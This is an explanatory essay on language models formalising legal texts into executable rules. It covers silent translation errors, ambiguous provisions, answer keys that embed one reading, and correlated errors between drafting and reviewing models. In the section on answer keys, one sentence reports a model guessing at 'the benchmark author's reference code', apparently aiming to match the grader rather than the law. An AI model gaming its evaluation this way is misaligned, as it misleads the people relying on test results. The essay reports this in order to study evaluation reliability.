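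GPT-5 mini scored 0.91 on exceptions, compared with 0.44 on conditions and 0.54 on requirements. The exceptions score may be high only because many rules have no exceptions, and two empty fields count as a match. The paper lists nested exceptions, dropped qualifiers and duties assigned to the wrong party as recurring failures. It also mentions that the pipeline can blur "may", "should" and "shall", which in a legal text can turn an option into a duty. The paper doesn't report how often any of these failures occurred.

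For most fields, the similarity score is a language model's rating of how close two wordings are. Rules with different wording can decide every case the same way, so a low score may exaggerate a fault. A high score may hide one, since a single added or missing "not" can change the decision in every case. The study did not run the 427 rules on cases with known answers. It did test three health-privacy rules on a chatbot, and violations fell from 34% to 5% across 60 prompts, again as judged by a model. That trial shows that a few rules can help, but it does not show that the pipeline extracts rules faithfully.

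A model can also skip a clause of the policy. The NOMOS retail rules omitted two clauses, one about where a refund may go and one that stops customers exchanging an item for the same item. Violations of these two clauses made up 21 of the 40 that the engine let through. The hand-written rules had not covered the clauses properly either, until an audit of the results exposed the gap. A missing rule is hard to spot in a review because the reviewer sees only the rules that exist. The reliable way to find one is to check each sentence of the policy for a matching rule.

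### Wrong thresholds and dates

A reviewer can check a number or date against the source if the source contains it. Lorenzo and colleagues show a housing-benefit rule that should have applied until the end of September 2023, but their best model's version ran until the end of December. In two other samples, the model made up realistic-looking dates that were not in the text. Part of the fault lies in the input, because a human translator could not have known those dates either, but a careful translator would have left them blank.

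The benchmark's scores barely change when a rule contains this kind of mistake, because they are based on how closely the code resembles the reference, not on running it. One of them, CodeBLEU, combines overlap in wording and keywords with similarity of structure and data flow. The best model scored 61.2 out of 100. A rule with one wrong date can easily outscore a correct rule written in a different style. In one sample, the model wrote "up to and including 30 April" where the reference had "before 1 May", and it lost points even though the two mean the same. The team had a few tests that run whole programs but left their use to future work. They describe the output as an aid to human translators and do not claim that anyone could use it unedited.

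Sometimes the right date is in a different document from the rule. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examines the Korean law on which companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. New size limits took effect in January 2015. Companies that had qualified under the old limits could keep their status until the end of March 2018, but that provision is in the addenda to an amending decree. A model that reads only the main text would write a rule that wrongly removes those companies' status more than three years early.

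Bae compared a hand-written rule with 10,901 annual statements in which listed companies reported their status. Adding one transitional provision to the rule raised its agreement with the statements from 83–86% to 89–90%. Four language models also wrote rules for the same law from different selections of its provisions, and no selection was better across all four. In Bae's comparison with US income tax, using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the returns, which shows that a date mistake can matter even when the formula is right.

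### Rules with the wrong meaning

The hardest faults to notice are in rules that have all the right parts and give plausible results but differ in meaning from the source. In January 2024, Wiles asked GPT-4 to translate four English statements into a formal notation for obligations, written in Wolfram Language. Wiles ran the code, told the model when something looked wrong, and eventually accepted all four translations. Three of them had faults of this kind, which Wiles discovered only by accident while preparing the paper, published in 2026.

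One statement required anyone who was blond, or who was not wearing a tie, to leave a room. The model's code told everyone to leave. It came with four tests, and in three of them the person did have to leave, so the results looked correct. The fourth person, Alice, wore a tie and was not blond, so she could have stayed, but the output told her to leave too. Wiles missed the error, and the model did not flag it.

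Another statement required a secretary to write down any action that the manager was obliged to take. This translation took three rounds of correction. In the last version, the model included a test with a man called Dave and noted that nothing should happen, because Dave is not a manager. The result shown next to that note was that the code imposed the duty anyway, because it checked whether the action was on a list but not who had to carry it out.

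The most impressive translation was of a rule that a satellite must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The model's code fetched real orbital data, but it measured distance along the Earth's surface, so if one spacecraft were 400 kilometres directly above another, the code would calculate the distance between them as zero. The code for the remaining statement, that every man must run, worked, but it labelled every input a man instead of checking whether it was one.

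Wiles does not give an error rate, and four statements from one old model, in one session with one judge, are not enough to estimate one. The study shows that silent errors can get past a reviewer who wrote the notation, ran the tests and wanted the project to succeed. In two of the three cases, a test had already exposed the fault, but nobody had compared the output with the right answer.

NOMOS produced a similar error in a trial on a telephone company's policy. The policy required agents to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The resulting rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check because it used a real condition and a real tool. Yu and colleagues found the fault by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without rules had completed its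 task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. The same condition correctly controlled the tool for restoring a suspended phone line and blocked none of the 44 calls to that tool.

The answer key used to grade a rule can also contain a silent error. The airline policy says that "basic economy flights cannot be modified", but it lets those passengers change cabin. The model's rule blocked both, because one tool handles both kinds of change. Yu and colleagues examined a sample of refusals and found at least four that blocked an upgrade the policy allowed. The hand-written rules that served as the answer key contained the same mistake. When the team checked the model's 228 airline refusals against them, all 228 counted as correct, including the wrong ones.

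### What the models of autumn 2026 get wrong

Many published error rates describe models that are now out of date. The food-assistance and Medicaid tests reported by Digital Government Hub were four experiments that the Beeck Center at Georgetown University ran in 2024 and early 2025, mostly on GPT-4o. In the first, chatbots answered eligibility questions less well when asked for all the criteria at once than when asked for one at a time. In the second, GPT-4o's summaries of official policy documents were usually accurate but often left out important parts. The third was the template test described earlier, in which GPT-4o got no income or asset limit right without the policy documents. It got every citizenship and work requirement right, probably because those vary less between states.

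In the fourth experiment, the team asked GPT-4o for working eligibility code. A simple prompt produced unusable code, and a detailed one produced code that ran but was only partly correct. When the team worked in stages, from summary to outline to code, the final program did not run. For complex tax code, *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani Khiabani, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) reports worst-case pass rates of 9% to 15% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and 45% for a group of cooperating agents built on a smaller model.

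Current models do far better on tax forms. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, gave seven models US federal and state tax forms with their official instructions. Each model had to write a small function in the programming language Lean for every line that a taxpayer would calculate. The team then ran the programs on accountant-prepared returns that the models had not seen. A return counted as correct only if every line was right. The table shows results for the 2025 tax year, both for a single draft and after the model revised its code using feedback from a separate set of test returns.

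| Model | Lines correct, one draft | Returns correct, one draft | Returns correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.8% | 62.5% | 95.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.9% | 55.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 52.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.4% | 27.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 54.7% | 0% | 0% |

The 66% that the paper's abstract reports for the most advanced model is GPT-6's score when it worked out the returns itself using web search. When GPT-6 wrote the rules and ordinary software ran them, its first draft was right for 95% of returns.

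A few wrong lines can make many tax returns wrong, because later lines use the results of earlier ones. Claude Opus 5.5 got nearly nine lines in ten right but only about half the returns. On the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5 got the refund line wrong, which made every return that led to a refund wrong but did not affect the others. Revision usually helped, but on the same forms it lowered the share of correct returns from 100% to 86.3% for GPT-6 and from 92.2% to 76.5% for Claude Opus 5.5.

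Han and colleagues also looked for errors that the test returns might miss. For 50 randomly chosen lines, they used an AI coding tool either to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's function always matched the reference or to find a case where the two differed. The tool proved a match for 43 lines. Of the other seven, Opus was wrong in six and the reference was wrong in one, giving widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of $200,000. Opus's error rate was therefore 12%, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

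One of the six, a silent error, came from a missing colon. On a Virginia form, Opus's code looked for a spouse's date of birth under the label "SpouseDOB", but the label in the data ended with a colon. The code found no date and carried on, so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older, and couples lost an exemption. The code's tax logic was correct, so a reviewer who compared it with the instructions would probably have approved it.

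Faults that stop a program from running have declined the most. In 2024, GPT-4o struggled to produce a stable program from a policy excerpt. GPT-6 now writes tax forms in Lean that run and give the right totals. Wrong limits are also less of a problem when the model has the current document. The 50-line sample shows that at least one leading model still makes silent errors. GPT-6's code could also contain them despite its perfect score, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of the alternative paths through the code.

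Tax forms are also easier to encode than benefit rules or insurance policies. The tax authority has already turned the statute into numbered steps, gathered each year's changes in one place and removed most of the branching, so a form contains few of the exception chains, cross-references and transitional dates that make the other texts hard. Nobody seems to have repeated the Beeck Center's experiments with the models of autumn 2026, or counted NOMOS's structural defects in rules that those models draft. The largest gap in the evidence concerns dropped exceptions. The studies that looked at them used older models and scored the wording of the rules, so nobody has measured how often a current model leaves out an exception that changes someone's result.

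## What counts as a correct rule when the source text can be read in several ways?

The expenses policy "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt" does not define "claim". Suppose an employee hands in one form with three taxi fares of 200 francs each. A receipt is needed if the claim is the whole form, which totals 600 francs, but not if each fare is a separate claim. A person reading the policy can leave that question open until such a form arrives. Whoever formalises the policy has to decide when writing the rule, because `amount(claim)` must refer to either the form's total or a single fare. They may make that choice without noticing it.

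When a text allows two results, the one it requires, S(x), depends on whose reading counts. For the expenses policy, the drafter's intent is enough, because the finance office wrote the sentence and can say what it meant. A statute has hundreds of authors, many of whom never thought about the point. Testers therefore tend to rely on an expert's reading, which is quick to get but may differ from another expert's. Official practice can supply thousands of answers, though an agency can apply a law wrongly for years. A court's ruling carries the most authority, but judges rule only on provisions that someone disputes. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) concludes that some jurisdictions may have no true reference answer for an encoded law.

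Even courts can leave unresolved which reading of a text is correct. Bae describes a Korean dispute over an old transitional provision in a tax act. The Supreme Court held that the provision had survived a complete rewriting of the act. The Constitutional Court held in 2012 that this reading was unconstitutional, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that such decisions do not bind the courts. A programmer who had to encode one reading could have cited a high court in support of either.

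### Comparing rules by the cases they decide differently

One way to study the problem is to compare several readings without declaring any correct. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law, including the right to have personal data erased, the test for unfair contract terms and the list of AI practices that the AI Act bans. Each model wrote one tree per provision. The root of each tree is the legal consequence, such as "the contract term is unfair". The leaves are facts or familiar legal concepts, and the points in between combine them with "and", "or" and their negations. Nine trees per provision make 36 pairs, or 360 across all ten provisions.

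Two trees rarely have the same leaves, because one model may split a concept that another keeps whole. Vernie and Grabmair used Claude Opus 4.6 to match concepts across the trees, after finding that its matches were more consistent over repeated runs than those of two other models. They then compared each pair of trees at the deepest concepts they shared, treating each concept as a yes-or-no variable.

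Write f_A(x) and f_B(x) for the two trees' answers in case x. The disagreement function is:

`f_A(x) XOR f_B(x)`

XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two parts is true, so the function is true in the cases that the trees decide differently.

Vernie and Grabmair illustrate it with an invented law. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It has to delete the data if "(a)" the retention period has expired; "(b)" the person has asked for erasure. No "and" or "or" joins the two grounds. Tree A takes either ground as enough, and tree B requires both. Let b stand for having a legal basis, p for an expired period and e for an erasure request:

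`f_A = b and not (p or e)`

`f_B = b and not (p and e)`

If b is false, both trees answer that the organisation may not keep the data. If b is true, they differ when "p or e" and "p and e" differ, which happens when exactly one of the two grounds holds. So:

`f_A XOR f_B = b and (p XOR e)`

| Legal basis (b) | Period expired (p) | Erasure requested (e) | Tree A: may keep? | Tree B: may keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
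| no | either | either | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The trees disagree on two of the eight combinations. Both cases are minimal, meaning that if any one of the three facts were left out, the trees would no longer be certain to disagree. In the story Vernie and Grabmair write for the first case, a hospital's retention period for a patient's records ended last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. Under tree A the hospital may no longer keep the records, but under tree B it still may.

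Nobody could draw this table for a real provision, since 30 variables already give more than a billion combinations. Instead, a SAT solver searches for one combination on which the trees differ. The software then drops every fact that doesn't affect the disagreement, records the minimal case that remains, and excludes every combination that case covers. The solver repeats the search until it proves that no disagreement is left.

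### Similar structure, different decisions

Pairs of trees with little in common nearly always agreed, but only because they shared too few concepts to disagree about. Vernie and Grabmair set those pairs aside and kept the 304 in which enough of the two trees matched. In about half of these, the two trees gave the same answer in every case. Each pair that disagreed had between one and 58,283 minimal cases.

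Drafts with more similar structures did not agree more closely. The correlation between the share of concepts that matched and the number of minimal cases was 0.09, where 0 means no relation. Even among the best-matching quarter of pairs, only 42% were equivalent. A reviewer who sees the same headings in two drafts therefore cannot assume that they decide cases alike.

The number of minimal cases is a poor guide to how often two rules would disagree in practice. A single minimal case that fixes one fact covers half of all combinations of facts, while thousands of cases that fix more facts may describe people who don't exist. The results also don't rank the models by accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's trees differed from the others in 71% of pairs and Qwen 3.5's in 32%, but a tree that differs from all the others may be the only correct one.

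Vernie and Grabmair picked 148 representative cases and had a model write each up as a short story that a lawyer could judge. One concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data such as the shape of the face. The ban exempts labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the story, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces, and nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets.

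Eight of the nine trees split evenly on whether the ban applies, and the ninth does not branch at this point. The trees from Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 ban the system because their law enforcement exception also requires that the data was lawfully acquired. Those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allow it because they treat law enforcement as an exception by itself. As in the invented deletion law, the trees differ on whether the conditions are joined by "and" or "or".

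Lawyers disagree about this clause too. According to Vernie and Grabmair, the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading. The law firm CMS, in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, summarises the exception as covering datasets acquired in line with EU or national law, with police use as an example. This summary is closer to the four trees that ban the system. But the guidelines are non-binding, as Pingen notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority over what the clause means. Until it rules, nobody can show that either group of models got the clause wrong.

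Other splits come from mistakes. In another story, a gym manager makes up a clause on the spot that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The customer cannot change it, and the gym cannot prove that the two sides negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's tree does not count the clause as unfair, because it requires both that the gym drafted the term in advance and that the gym failed to prove negotiation. Vernie and Grabmair say this is wrong, since the rule on proof only assigns the burden of proof. They also found that this tree and GLM-5.1's both treat drafting in advance as part of the definition of a term that was not negotiated, when the directive gives it only as one situation that always counts. Comparing the two trees could not have exposed this shared error, because XOR is false wherever both make the same mistake.

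The models saw only the text of each article. A lawyer would also read the related articles, the official guidance and the case law, which would probably resolve some of the splits. Vernie and Grabmair could not verify the concept matching, because two lawyers might match the same concepts differently. A better matcher could change their percentages, but the split over Article 5 comes from the wording of the law.

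### People disagree as well

American judges have divided over the same kind of choice. A federal law lets some drug offenders avoid a mandatory minimum sentence if the court finds that the defendant "does not have" (A) more than four criminal history points, (B) a prior three-point offence, "and" (C) a prior two-point violent offence. As midpage's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) explains, Mark Pulsifer met the first two descriptions but not the third. He argued that the law shuts out only people who meet all three. The government argued that any one is enough. As rules for who qualifies, the two readings are:

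`Pulsifer: not (A and B and C)`

`Government: not (A or B or C)`

The federal appeals courts had split on the question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Drug Offense Sentencing Relief* (2024). Mann's *Supreme Court limits “safety valve” in federal sentencing law* reports that the Supreme Court sided with the government by six votes to three. A programmer could have defended either formula in 2023, but only the government's has been correct since the March 2024 decision.

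Encoders with legal training also produce different rules from the same text. In late 2020, an Australian research team asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of the Copyright Act 1968. In the first week, they worked alone on four exceptions that allow people to use a work without permission for purposes such as study, criticism, parody or news reporting. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of key terms, then encoded three other sections separately. The researchers measured how many terms and rules each pair of encoders shared, before and after tidying differences in naming and format.

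| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

These figures exaggerate the legal disagreement because they compare wording. One coder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, and the score would count the two versions as different even though they give the same result in every case. The experiment also cannot show how much the meeting helped, because it had only three coders and the sections changed each week.

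Some of the differences did affect the meaning. The Act says that "regard shall be had" to five matters when deciding whether use for research or study is fair. One coder recorded these as plain facts, although the Act imposes a duty to consider them. One coder also merged "research or study" into a single condition, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* cites the experiment as evidence that an encoding depends on how its author understands the law's purpose and context. Nobody seems to have run Vernie and Grabmair's comparison on human encodings, so it is unclear whether models diverge more than lawyers do.

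### What happens when the answer key changes

If experts differ, a rule that matches one expert's answer key may only reflect that expert's reading. Bae measured this with LexTemporis, the Korean test set on small and medium-sized companies. It contains 10,901 firm-years (each is one company's annual report for one year) from 1,677 companies between 2015 and 2023. Every model-written rule received two scores, one for agreement with Bae's hand-written reference rule and one for agreement with the status the companies had reported for themselves.

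The transitional provision that protected companies until 31 March 2018 mattered most in the reports for 2015 to 2017. Adding it to the reference rule raised agreement with the reports by only about one percentage point over all nine years, so an overall score would have made leaving it out look minor.

The provision also contains a sentence with two possible readings. Korean law normally gives a company that outgrows the limits a three-year grace period, but under this sentence, companies with the transitional protection do not get one. On the generous reading, this applies only while the protection lasts, so a company that was still too large in April 2018 could then begin its three years. On the strict reading, such a company never gets a grace period and lost its status on 1 April 2018. Bae adopted the strict reading. The readings give different answers for 189 firm-years, and the companies'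 reports matched the strict reading in 130 of them and the generous reading in 59.

This is decent evidence for the strict reading. A company that reports itself as too large gives up tax and procurement benefits, so it has little reason to be careless about it. Many of the companies that kept claiming the status had repeated the previous year's sentence word for word. But the result depends on a small number of labels. Before an audit corrected errors in how Bae's software had read the reports, the split was 113 to 104. A practising lawyer also preferred the strict reading but recommended presenting both. Bae found no court or ministry that had decided the question.

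The scores of model-written rules depended heavily on the answer key. Rules that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote from Bae's selection of provisions agreed with the reference rule in 98.9% of cases and with the companies' reports in 89.0%. The reference rule itself agreed with the reports in only 89.1% of cases, and most mismatches in a sample seemed to come from missing facts, such as who owned the company, so the lower score does not show that the model got a further 10% of cases wrong. The 98.9% measures how closely the model reproduced Bae's reading, not whether that reading was correct.

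The gap between sets of rules also depended on the answer key. The rules Gemini wrote from Bae's selection scored 2.1 percentage points higher than those it wrote from a shorter fixed list of provisions when the answer key was the reference rule, but only 0.6 points higher when it was the companies' reports. They scored higher than rules written without any legal text by 5.0 points against the reference rule and 2.4 points against the companies' reports.

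Some shrinkage is expected from arithmetic alone. Suppose one rule agrees with the reference rule in 100 more cases than another does. If the reference rule matches the reports in 89 of those cases and contradicts them in 11, the first rule's lead in matching the reports is 89 − 11, or 78. In general, a lead shrinks to 2p − 1 of its size, where p is the share of cases in which the reference rule matches the reports. Here p is 0.891, so a lead should shrink to about 78% of its size. Gemini's leads shrank further, to between 28% and 60%, so a disproportionate share of the apparent improvement came from cases in which the reference rule contradicted the reports.

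Bae chose the 78% yardstick after seeing the results for two of the four models, and so treats this result as exploratory. The lead also shrank for Claude Opus 5.5 and, less clearly, for Claude Haiku 5.5, but not for GPT-OSS 120B. Regardless of these figures, if the same person interprets the law and writes the answer key, a rule that repeats that person's misreading will be marked correct.

Tests can carry the same bias. Bae wrote properties that every rule had to satisfy, and one of them assumed the strict reading. A rule drafted without the transitional provision failed that test, so the model rewrote it to comply. Where the two versions differed, the new one matched the companies' reports in 215 cases and the old one in 170. On the labels used before the audit, the old one had matched more often, by 212 to 192. The test could enforce Bae's reading but could not show that it was correct.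 In a separate test on German hospital rules, one model's answer included notes guessing at "the benchmark author's reference code", which suggests that a model may try to match the grader instead of following the law.

Company reports are an independent check, but they give the companies' own assessments, not the law, and the audit of the financial statements does not cover them. Official decisions can also be legally wrong. An answer key made from Robodebt's decisions would have marked income averaging as correct. Agencies generally follow the interpretations published by Korea's Ministry of Government Legislation, but these do not bind the courts. Bae holds that a reading that contradicts practice needs a reason, but that matching practice does not replace a legal argument. That seems right, and it makes records of practice most useful for catching misreadings that the rule's author never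 suspected.

### Who may settle an ambiguity?

Whoever chooses between "and" and "or" in Article 5 decides whether a police force may use a system that infers race. Critics of legal software object that this decision belongs to a legislature, an agency or a court. Legislators sometimes leave a phrase vague on purpose, so that courts can apply it to unforeseen situations. A programmer who replaces the phrase with a fixed test removes that flexibility for everyone the software covers, without a vote, a hearing or published reasons. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) argues that such changes evade democratic oversight.

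Their experiment shows how this can happen even when nobody wants to change the law. They asked 15 teams, mostly students, to turn an extract from US bankruptcy law into an advice tool. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Thirteen of the 15 tools mishandled the requirement to assess each type of debt separately, even though nobody disputes the meaning of that part of the extract.

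The extract also allows a court to cancel student loans if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". American courts use two different tests for this, depending on the region, and both leave room for judgement. All six mixed teams saw that the phrase was ambiguous, and five made it stricter than the courts do. Several replaced "a minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, because a program can compare an income with a number, but courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. The sixth team declined to encode the phrase and told users to consult a lawyer. None of the teams without a law student recognised the ambiguity. Six passed the phrase to the user unexplained, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the hardship exception out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.

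The teams worked for a few hours in 2021, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a well-funded agency would perform. The tendency to choose whatever is easy to compute is a more general problem. It can favour one side. Here, the version that was easier to compute was harsher on debtors.

When a model writes the rule, the choice between readings may go unnoticed. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a related argument about judges who ask a model what a contested word means, for instance whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a ban on vehicles in a park. The model's answer favours one view of what the word should cover and leaves out the rival readings in dispute, yet it looks like a fact about language. It also bypasses the public reasoning that makes a judgment legitimate.

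Making models more consistent does not answer this objection. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives models instructions based on the principles judges use to interpret statutes, and repeatedly rewrites rules to make them less ambiguous. Both steps made the models' readings more consistent in early tests. The paper compares the rewriting to agency rule-making, but agencies get their rule-making powers from the legislature, and a software team that narrows a statute has no such powers.

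One reply to the critics is that ambiguity remains when people apply a text by hand. Caseworkers settle the same questions one file at a time, perhaps differently in each office and often without writing down a reason. Formalising the text exposes these questions before anyone receives a decision, if somebody looks for them. The team can then ask the body with the power to answer them. Vernie and Grabmair's stories suit such questions because an official who has never seen a logic tree can say whether the hospital may keep its records.

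Which body can give an official answer depends on the text. A finance office can say what its own expenses policy means. An agency can issue guidance on a statute, or make a regulation if it has the power, and a legislature can amend the wording. Getting an answer from a court is harder. Australian federal courts, for example, can rule only on an actual dispute about someone's rights or duties, so they cannot approve an encoding in advance. Any official answer other than a court ruling is therefore provisional. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes pairing legal provisions with code, addresses this by giving the code only the authority that the enacting legislation grants it. The provision keeps its ordinary text, and courts interpret it as before.

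The reply covers only the choices that somebody notices. When models share a misreading, their outputs don't prompt anyone to ask about it. The competent body may also be slow to answer or have an interest in the outcome. In the Robodebt case, officials had legal advice about the problem and went ahead with the scheme.

An organisation can keep working while it waits by encoding both readings and sending a case to a person only when the readings give different results, which is exactly when `f_A XOR f_B` is true. In Bae's data, the two readings of the transitional provision differ in 189 of 10,901 firm-years, or 1.7%. An agency could decide the other 98.3% without choosing between them.

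That approach works when the text has a few distinct readings, but not for terms such as "undue hardship" and "good character", which require a judgement about each case. No list of readings will cover the possibilities, so a person should make that judgement. The coders in the copyright experiment marked such terms with an asterisk and a note that a person had to interpret them. An engine can still handle the rest of the provision, such as deadlines and income limits, and take the person's finding as an input.

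German hospital law depends partly on a judgement that a simple rule leaves out. To be allowed to perform certain operations, a hospital must forecast that it will do a minimum number each year, and health insurers can reject the forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Bae tested a rule that looked only at the number of operations and the formal exceptions. Depending on how the operations were counted, its results matched the insurers' decisions in 83% to 90% of 7,845 cases. Approving every hospital would have matched 91.7%. Among hospitals below the minimum with no formal exception, the share that still received permission rose from 34% for 2021 to 64% for 2022, when insurers could take the pandemic into account. Bae concludes that software can encode the procedure but cannot decide whether a doubt is justified.

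## Does it matter who or what wrote a rule that anyone can read?

Once somebody has chosen between two readings of a text, the finished rule looks the same whether a lawyer or a language model made the choice. This suggests an argument for ignoring authorship altogether:

1. What a rule does depends only on its text.
2. Anyone can read the text.
3. So inspection can reveal everything that matters about the rule, and its author is irrelevant.

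The first premise is sound, because the result E(r, x) depends only on the rule and the case. If a lawyer and a model both write `NeedsReceipt(claim) if amount(claim) > 500`, the same employees will need receipts. Mathematicians likewise check a proof's steps without asking who found it.

The model does its work in the authoring stage, so when the engine refuses an applicant, a caseworker can read the rule it applied. This answers a common objection to using models to encode law, that nobody can follow how a model arrives at its output. Soni and Kennedy see this "black box" problem as a key obstacle.

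Inspection can even expose prejudice. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) counts a program as biased if its result changes when only a protected attribute, such as gender, changes:

`f(np, p) ≠ f(np, p′)`

Here p and p′ are two values of the protected attribute, and np is everything else about the person. Anyone can run each case with both values and compare the results. The test suits programs like those in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), which decide on hiring, college admission and medical treatment, and it works equally well on code that people wrote. But it detects only direct use of the attribute, so a rule that refuses people from certain postcodes could pass, and readers could miss the fault, even if it excludes mostly one ethnic group.

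### Why the author's error rate still matters

Suppose 5% of author A's draft rules are faulty and 20% of author B's are. A check catches 80% of faulty drafts and never rejects a correct one. The table shows the results for 1,000 drafts from each author. The last column shows the results if B also wrote the check and it catches only 40% of B's faulty drafts.

| | Author A | Author B | Author B, own check |
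|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Faulty drafts caught | 40 | 160 | 80 |
| Faulty rules that pass | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| All rules that pass | 960 | 840 | 920 |
| Share of passing rules that are faulty | 1.0% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

In general, if a share f of drafts is faulty and the check catches a share c of those, the faulty share of the rules that pass is:

`f(1 − c) / (f(1 − c) + 1 − f)`

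If c is 1, the result is zero for every author, and the argument for indifference succeeds. If c is any lower, an adopter who knows nothing about the author has less reason to trust one of B's rules than one of A's, even though both passed the same check. The check would have to catch about 96% of faults to bring B's rules down to A's 1%.

The percentages are invented, and either author could be the human. The author's identity matters only as a guide to the error rate. An "AI-written" label alone is a poor guide, because in the tax-form experiment described earlier, the share of returns that a first draft got right ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the model.

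### Checks that repeat the author's mistake

The drop from 80% to 40% is also an assumption, but experiments have found drops of a similar proportion. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write solutions to programming tasks and kept faulty ones that were fairly hard to catch. Tests that the models wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone.

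Having the model review its own tests took Claude Haiku 4.5 from 4,374 tests to 7,789, but they still caught fewer faults than the tests from the description alone. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the cause is wrong expected results. A model that has written "at least 500" into the receipt rule may well test a claim for exactly 500 francs, but it will record "receipt needed" as the right answer.

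The same model wrote the tests in both conditions, so the experiment measures only the harm of seeing the code. *Coding Triangle* (2025) provides some evidence on the harm of sharing an author. When models wrote both the test inputs and the expected outputs, their solutions passed up to 40% more often than on the real tests. When the models generated random inputs and the outputs came from correct solutions, the difference was at most 5%. The models' own tests still caught some errors, so a model can usefully suggest test cases, but somebody else should supply the expected outputs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise concludes that people still have to validate the expected results.

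A second model may share the first one's mistakes too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they do so individually at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the joint rate is:

`p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))`

Suppose a drafting model and a reviewing model each accept a tempting misreading of a statute 20% of the time. The formula then gives the probability that both accept it as 0.04 + 0.16ρ. If their errors are independent, both models are wrong 4% of the time, so the reviewer catches 80% of the drafter's misreadings. If the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong 12% of the time, and the reviewer catches only 40%. The table shows both catch rates.

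Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. At those correlations, the reviewer in the example would catch 51% and 59% of misreadings, respectively. In their data, though, changing family hardly affected how often both models accepted false claims. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activations and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Making the reviewer more accurate helps more. If its error rate falls from 20% to 10% and the correlation stays at 0.36, it catches 68% of misreadings.

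Adding more models also has disappointing results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. More accurate models also tend to make more similar errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), so better models will not necessarily solve the problem.

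Voting helps a little with code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the vote achieved less than 30% of the gain possible with independent errors.

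### One misreading in many organisations

Suppose 50 benefit offices encode the same statute, and each drafter has a 10% chance of misreading a particular exception. If the drafters err independently, about five offices will get it wrong. An advice charity that works with several offices may notice that they treat the same client differently.

Now suppose all 50 offices use one model that always reads the exception the same way. The model has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is, every office is wrong. The expected number of faulty offices is still five, but comparing offices would not reveal the error, and a person refused by one office would be refused by the others too. Real offices would fall between the two cases, because their prompts differ and models vary from run to run.

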